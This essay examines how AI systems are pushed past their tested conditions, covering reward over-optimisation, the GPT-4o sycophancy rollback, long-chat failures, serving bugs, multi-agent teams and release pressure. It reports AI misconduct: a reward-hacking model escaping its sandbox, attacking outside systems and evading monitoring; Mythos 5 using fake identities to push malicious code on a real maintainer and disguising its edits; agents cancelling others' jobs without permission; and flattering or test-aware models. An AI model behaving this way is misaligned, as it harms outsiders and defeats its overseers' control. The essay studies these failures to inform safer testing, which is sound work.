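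In one test, a small model started with 8.2 per cent of number puzzles right. After 40 training steps with an up-to-date sampler, it scored 46.5 per cent. When the sampler kept the original copy of the model for all 40 steps, the score fell to 0.2 per cent without correction and rose to only 32 per cent with the best correction. This is an extreme case, because 40 steps is a long time to go without an update when a model is changing quickly. It also shows that a run can be stable and still learn much less than it would have with an up-to-date sampler.

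Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences, since even a tiny one can send a token to a different expert. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes a run that collapsed at step 100. When the training software reused the sampler's choice of experts, training stayed stable for all 250 steps of the test. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek has done the same since an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, and found it "crucial" for stability.

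### Too much training against an imperfect score

Training can also go wrong while every measurement looks good. Developers cannot ask people to judge millions of answers, so they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality the developers want. Over-optimisation means training against the proxy past the point where real quality starts to fall.

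Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where that point lies. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans and provided the "true" score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons to serve as proxies, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the true score.

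The simplest method they used was best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers to each question and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. A larger n applies more pressure. To measure the pressure, they used the KL divergence, which describes how much the probabilities of the selected answers differ from those of the original model. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is

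KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed the curve

R = d(a − bd)

Here a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how fast the proxy's errors take over. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It then falls, and by d = a/b, twice that distance, all the improvement is gone.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25, values made up for illustration, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 answers.

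| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising down the table, so anyone who watched only that score would choose the last row. That row uses over 400 times as much computing as the row with the best actual result, and it gives a worse result than choosing from 16 answers.

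Best-of-n limits the damage because d grows very slowly with n. The model would have to write about 24 million answers to each question to lose the whole gain in this example. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The true reward followed a slightly different curve, d(a − b log d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

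The researchers derived the best-of-n curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They went past the peak deliberately, as engineers do when they bend a wing until it breaks. The values of a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so developers could estimate the peak for a large reward model by testing smaller ones. But to find the peak, they must compare the proxy with a better measure of quality. In ordinary training, that means paying people to judge answers during the run.

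Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

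*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that quality grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the logarithm is the smaller of the two, further optimisation brings no benefit. More comparisons raise the maximum quality only slowly. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 would raise it by about 3 per cent.

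A better reward model isn't a sure remedy either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before giving a score. They beat simpler ones on fixed test sets, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once they were used to train another model. Results on a fixed test set are therefore a poor guide to how much optimisation a reward model can take.

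### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which developers call sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

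OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

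The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

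OpenAI chose the good metrics over the testers' impressions because users seemed to like the model. It later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

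The A/B test was weak because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, training on those clicks produces more flattery, which then raises the model's score on a test that counts them. A useful check needed to measure something else, as the expert testers did. In its first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

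It is less clear that this was over-optimisation in the strict sense. Gao and colleagues kept the proxy the same and optimised harder against it, whereas OpenAI changed the proxy. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal.

The case still counts as overdriving. OpenAI stressed the system by putting extra weight on users' approval, and nobody had tested how the combined changes affected sycophancy. The company knew of the general risk and overruled a vague warning about this model because users seemed to prefer the new version. The extra stress probably caused the failure. Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers look good.

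### Reward hacking

A model can also learn to get a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the answer key. This is called reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how far it can go by giving a model the size of the company's Opus models a large amount of reinforcement learning in 80 environments. The environments came from the company's real training, and the researchers knew that a model could cheat in each one.

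The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse in other ways. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It also tried to get around safety monitoring. The version before this training never made unauthorised attacks in the same tests, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

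The researchers found that the model still behaved well when a test had no obvious grader or when misbehaving could not earn a high score. They found no signs that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. They had picked environments with known flaws, which Anthropic works hard to find and fix in its normal training, and they consider the experiment a plausible picture of a real training run without that work. Like the tests with 60,000 answers, the experiment pushed a system to failure on purpose and in simulation, so it was not overdriving.

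The model's good behaviour in ordinary tests makes it hard to set a limit. One of the researchers wrote that it is very hard to tell from normal evaluations that this model is misaligned. A developer could therefore train well past the safe point, test the model on everyday tasks and find nothing wrong. The same researcher expects reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter.

Anthropic has had this difficulty with its own released models. After several real incidents in cybersecurity tests, it admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It could not find a single cause. It did find that a related fault, biased reasoning, had become less common in its newer models, and it thinks better training environments are the reason. It has since added tests for the behaviour in those incidents, including a hacking exercise deliberately set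 up so that the model cannot solve it without breaking the rules.

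## Deployed models run outside the conditions they were tested in

After release, a developer no longer controls all the conditions in which a model runs. Users decide how long to talk to it, and businesses decide how many copies to run and what those copies may do. The company serving the model decides how many requests each machine handles at once. Any of these choices can take a model beyond its tested range without changing the model.

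### Long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of people. They came from more than 169 countries, according to *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week. When some of them had long conversations with the chatbot, its replies became strange. *Bing Unbound*, a collection of examples from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. The chatbot also told a Verge reporter that it had controlled its developers' webcams without their knowledge.

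TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes Microsoft's explanation that after 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. A model of this kind reprocesses the whole conversation with each new message, including its own replies, so one odd reply makes another more likely. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot could also start responding to the user's tone. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen how people would use the chat.

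Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, as Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic* reported. A turn is one question and one reply. Five days later the company raised the limits to six and 60, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*, and said it meant to raise them further.

Fifteen turns was roughly where the trouble showed up in use, but Microsoft had not measured it as the point of failure. The five-turn limit, a third of that, therefore can't be treated as a safety factor of three, which would be twice the usual figure for aircraft structures. Fortune also describes an exchange in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after several questions, when the user turned out to be a journalist. Short chats could therefore produce such replies too, though long ones probably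 made them more common.

A five-turn limit would make many of today's products useless, because people now use chatbots for long pieces of work and for personal support. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, then, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI knew that this limit existed but did not say how many messages it took to reach it, and people were already using the product both within and beyond it.

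According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91 per cent of test cases about suicide, up from 77 per cent, and was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, harder conversations. If the 95 per cent applies to whole conversations, about one in twenty goes wrong. If it applies to single replies, and mistakes are independent, a conversation with twenty difficult replies has only about a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so neither reading gives the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge gradually.

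The advertised context window doesn't show how long a conversation can safely be, either, because a model may use the text less well as it gets longer. Agents on long tasks can fill even a very large window. Their software then replaces the earlier text with a summary (compaction), and the model continues from there. A test that fits within one window is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on a task that needs several summaries.

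### Serving many users at once

Much of the work of running a large model is moving its numbers from memory to the processor. A server can save time by grouping requests into a batch, so that it fetches each number once and uses it for all of them. Larger batches let the same hardware handle more requests.

Batching can change the answers slightly, because a different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers and cause the small rounding differences described earlier. These usually have no visible effect. But when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

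Suppose a change in batch size alters one token in every 10,000, a rate made up for illustration. A 500-token answer would then have about a 5 per cent chance of changing, and an agent's 20,000-token output would have an 86 per cent chance. A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, but a developer can't expect a long task to run exactly the same way on a busy server as it did in a test.

Reduced precision saves time because it leaves less data to move. The earlier experiments with BF16 showed that a format can work well for ordinary answers and still ruin a training run, so each new use needs its own test. Routing software sends each request to one of many machines, which can also affect the result if the machines aren't equivalent. Companies often serve one model on several kinds of chip, with different software for each.

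In August and September 2025, three bugs sometimes made Claude's answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), as reproduced on a third-party site. The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first, but this rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change to the routing software. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

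A wrong setting on some servers caused the second bug, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third bug affected how the software chose the next token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually keeps only the most likely few and picks one. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those few. According to snowan's notes on the postmortem, in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers added to the problem. Anthropic switched to an exact method.

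Anthropic's ordinary evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the matter resolved on 17 September.

In the postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, a statement Willison (2025) also quotes. InfoQ (2025) reported that heavy load had caused none of the bugs, and nothing in the postmortem contradicts this. But one of the bugs did come from a change made for speed, since the approximate method existed to save time. Anthropic had relied on a shortcut whose failures its tests could not detect, though it had not chosen to give worse answers. This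 is a milder version of the charge against Whitehouse.

Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced about six weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model. The model and the servers running it were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change reached a different group of users on its own schedule, so their complaints did not match. The first change lowered the model's reasoning effort. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but someone presumably chose the lower setting, and the company's own system cards show that effort can affect results. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

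### From one agent to a team

Developers mostly test how a model behaves when it works alone for one user. A business that runs nine copies working together is relying on a limit that was tested under different conditions.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how well that limit carries over. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000.

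The researchers made these goals impossible to meet together. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no mistakes, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it could catch at most half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget.

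The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran each setup about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means they missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

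A second task showed that nobody could have predicted these gaps from the model alone. The agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance readership against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that each agent was leaving safety to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A programmer agent that writes one module may never run the finished program, and may ignore a fault outside its own part. To check, they had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference fell to four points once the researchers allowed for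 those three behaviours.

This is good evidence for the explanation of the sepsis results, but it has weaknesses. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for each one. The same three behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task. All the models came from one company.

Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. It also reduced the savings, because a program that catches more sepsis has to treat more patients.

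Those agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something scarce. It compared such a team with one coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In the first, between four and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers had to get their changes through a shared queue before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic had to move a routine patient to fit in an urgent one. The table shows results for two models in these three settings. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last gives the share of cases in which the clinic saw the urgent patient in time and rebooked the routine one.

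| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers' queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the computing setting, adding agents made many of them do nothing. As teams grew from four to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who looked only at the total score might have preferred the agents that interfered.

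In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message.

The best remedies depended on the setting. Software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before, compared with 45.5 per cent when the runs were simply repeated. In the clinic, three clear instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator. A team therefore doesn't have to do worse than one agent. These teams did worse because nobody had designed them for their task, and in the clinic the Opus 5 agents even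 did better when they could not message one another.

Copies of one model can also make the same mistake. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which travel times depended on how many others chose the same road. Given the same forecast about other drivers, people spread out, but the agents responded alike. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under an hour, while none of the agents did. The earlier estimate of rare failures assumed that tests were independent, but thousands of copies that receive the same message can all respond wrongly at once.

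### The July 2026 security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had AI agents try to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI wanted to find out the most the models could do, and both choices were standard in its cyber tests.

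In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

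The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it on an isolated system.

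AISI gave several causes. In some runs, its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought well-trained models would not need that instruction. Most importantly, it had accepted the risk of internet access when testing earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

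The test doesn't neatly fit the definition of overdriving, because AISI was trying to measure the models, not get more work from them. It was more like a test flight, except that the maintainer was part of it without knowing.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) investigated why the model carried out the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In the original run, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. The researchers took a summary of its work from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

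More evidence changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside its task. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample when it resumed work. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three samples out of 25. A safety test made up only of direct questions would have missed these attacks.

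The model also took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers found 15 kinds of poor argument like this, and all of them supported carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they could not confirm this without details of the training.

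They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The rates were much lower for newer Anthropic models, at 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement would carry over to real use. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of samples. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test may not show how it behaves in other conditions. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret. In 89 per cent of samples it stated that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might have acted differently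 on the real internet.

Anthropic and AISI each accepted part of the blame. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely. By October, it was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began building monitors that watch tests as they run. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

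OpenAI handled a similar surprise with less risk to outsiders. A model it had built to work alone for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI reported in 2026 that during internal use the model showed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. Because only a limited group had access and OpenAI was monitoring their use, it could pause the model, write new tests based on what it had seen, improve the safeguards and then restore access. Test pilots take a similar approach when they increase speed in steps.

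### When answers are cheap to check

Some developers have run systems far outside familiar conditions and got excellent results. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. Paliskara and colleagues cite the result as an example of what many agents can achieve together. No earlier test could have shown that a team of that size would work reliably, but this hardly mattered because a computer program checked the finished proof line by line.

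Much depends on the check. For example, suppose agents produce 10,000 answers to a hard problem and only ten are right. The check accepts all ten, but it also accepts a small share of the wrong answers.

| Share of wrong answers the check accepts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 10 | 50% |
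| 0.01% | About 1 | 10 | 91% |
| None | 0 | 10 | 100% |

With a perfect check, agents can be wrong 999 times in 1,000 and still produce a result that people can trust. More attempts then only use more computing time. At that success rate, if the check is wrong 1 per cent of the time, most of the accepted answers are wrong. The experiments with reward models showed the same danger, as choosing from more answers eventually favoured the ones that scored higher than they deserved. A proof checker comes very close to the last row, as long as people have stated the problem correctly in its language.

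Programming has weaker checks, but they seem to have been good enough in at least one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer did double, and the share that someone later had to undo did not rise. That share counts only faults that somebody noticed and reversed, so it could miss slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

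A developer can worry less about how reliable the agents are when their answers are easy to check, but only if the answer is all that matters. The answer to AISI's challenge was very easy to check, as the agent either retrieved a protected piece of data or it did not. That check could not protect the maintainer, because the harm would have come from what the agent did on the way to the answer. The sepsis teams also had a check available, since any of the nine agents could have run the finished program on the training data and counted the patients it missed, but in many runs none did.

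## Release deadlines and shortened testing

A launch date limits how long a company can test. Field refused Whitehouse three months of tests so as not to miss the summer, and AI developers are under pressure to release before their rivals. Research on accidents suggests that developers may not know when they go past what they have tested, because an organisation can drift past a safe limit through many small decisions that each look sensible to the people making them.

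### Two theories of drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

People constantly vary how they do their jobs. Managers steer them towards cheaper methods, and they tend towards easier ones. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of what is safe. Overspending and overwork show up quickly, but the safety limit is often invisible until someone crosses it. Backup protections make it even harder to see, because skipping one precaution has no visible effect while the others hold.

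Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* explains that Rasmussen also thought nobody follows every rule to the letter, so "human error" often just means a departure from an idealised description of the job. He doubted that a wider safety margin would help for long, since the same pressures would reduce it, and preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it. If he was right, the margins that AI companies choose for themselves may shrink in the same way.

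The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people inside an organisation come to accept this kind of drift, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Her main example was the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

### The Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and the design did not allow for any damage to either.

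Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated and thought they understood the cause. Later flights went well, but then the damage came back. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they tried a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. Redesigning the joint would have stopped the flights. Instead, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its own requirements for the rings, so a small amount of erosion no longer grounded a shuttle.

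In Vaughan's account, NASA repeatedly went through the same cycle. Engineers reported a sign of danger, the organisation acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Reviewers compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original standard, so the limit shifted without anyone deciding to change it.

Testing time could shrink in the same way. Suppose a lab tests its first model for 180 days, then cuts testing time by 15 per cent for each new model because the last release went fine. After ten cuts, it tests for about 35 days, although no single cut looked drastic.

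The coldest launch before Challenger's was in January 1985, with the O-rings at about 53°F. Gas got past the first ring in two joints and left soot behind it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged them, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how faith in the backup ring reduced a firm limit to the remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". The shuttle launched two hours late, when the air had warmed to 36°F.

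The engineers had trouble proving their case because one of the warmest flights, at 75°F, had also damaged a ring. But that evening they looked mainly at flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all 24 earlier flights. All four with rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was

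(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This overstates the case a little, because it picks the dividing line after seeing the results. Still, the data that NASA and Thiokol already had pointed much more strongly to the cold than anyone showed that night.

Everyone on the call knew that the forecast temperature was well below that of any earlier flight. The commission and the press concluded that managers under pressure had knowingly overridden their engineers. Vaughan disagreed. Psych Safety summarises her finding that nobody broke a rule or knowingly risked lives. She calls the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Her paper *System Effects* adds that NASA treated the still-experimental shuttle as an ordinary working vehicle. Every mission came back with something wrong, so damaged rings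 didn't stand out.

AISI's July 2026 security test fits this pattern well because the institute was still relying on an internet access decision it had made for weaker models. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update fits less well because it was one choice over a few weeks. But it resembles the night before the launch, because people with a vague worry had to argue against numbers that looked good.

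### How long AI developers test

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, according to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

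OpenAI told the paper that it balanced speed and thoroughness well and that automated tests had made the work faster. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. That version let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

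Anthropic has also given outside testers little time. They had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

| Model or rule | Who had the time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released in 2023 | OpenAI's testers | Six months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's safety team | One week |
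| OpenAI's models in early 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, 2025 | Outside testers | One week each |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators, for most model evaluations | At least 20 business days |

These figures measure different things, and the ones for OpenAI come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. No public record seems to measure testing time the same way for every release, so it is hard to tell whether it shrank further in 2026. The pace of releases is indirect evidence. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1, so a six-month test of the older model would have been less than half finished.

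OpenAI's point about automation is partly right. A company can run thousands of short tests at once, and a week of automated testing may cover more than a month of typing questions by hand. But some testing has to happen in sequence. If a task takes a model 20 hours, and the tester needs to see the result before designing the next task, a week allows only eight rounds. *Expanding External Access* says that outside testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that failed.

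More testing time before release also doesn't help with earlier problems. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before the public did. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months, and Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks arise during that period. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, an outside group with roughly the access of an employee.

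### Why a company might go ahead anyway

Competition can make people take risks they would otherwise avoid. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Their general appetite for risk did not fully explain the results. A game is very different from a company with lawyers and a safety team, but the finding suggests that a cautious company may become less cautious when it is losing.

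*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, quotes one who thinks firms will probably release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable", and who cites the car and chemical industries as precedents. This is a prediction about motives, and the survey can't show that any AI company has behaved this way.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that could both develop AI at a safe pace, g, where full speed is 1. If one secretly goes at full speed and the other takes a time L to notice, the cheat gains a lasting lead of

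L × (1 − g)

If firms agree to develop at half speed but see each other's progress with a six-month lag, a firm that cheats can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. A shorter lag reduces the gain from cheating, so firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. The paper suggests that an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could report this progress.

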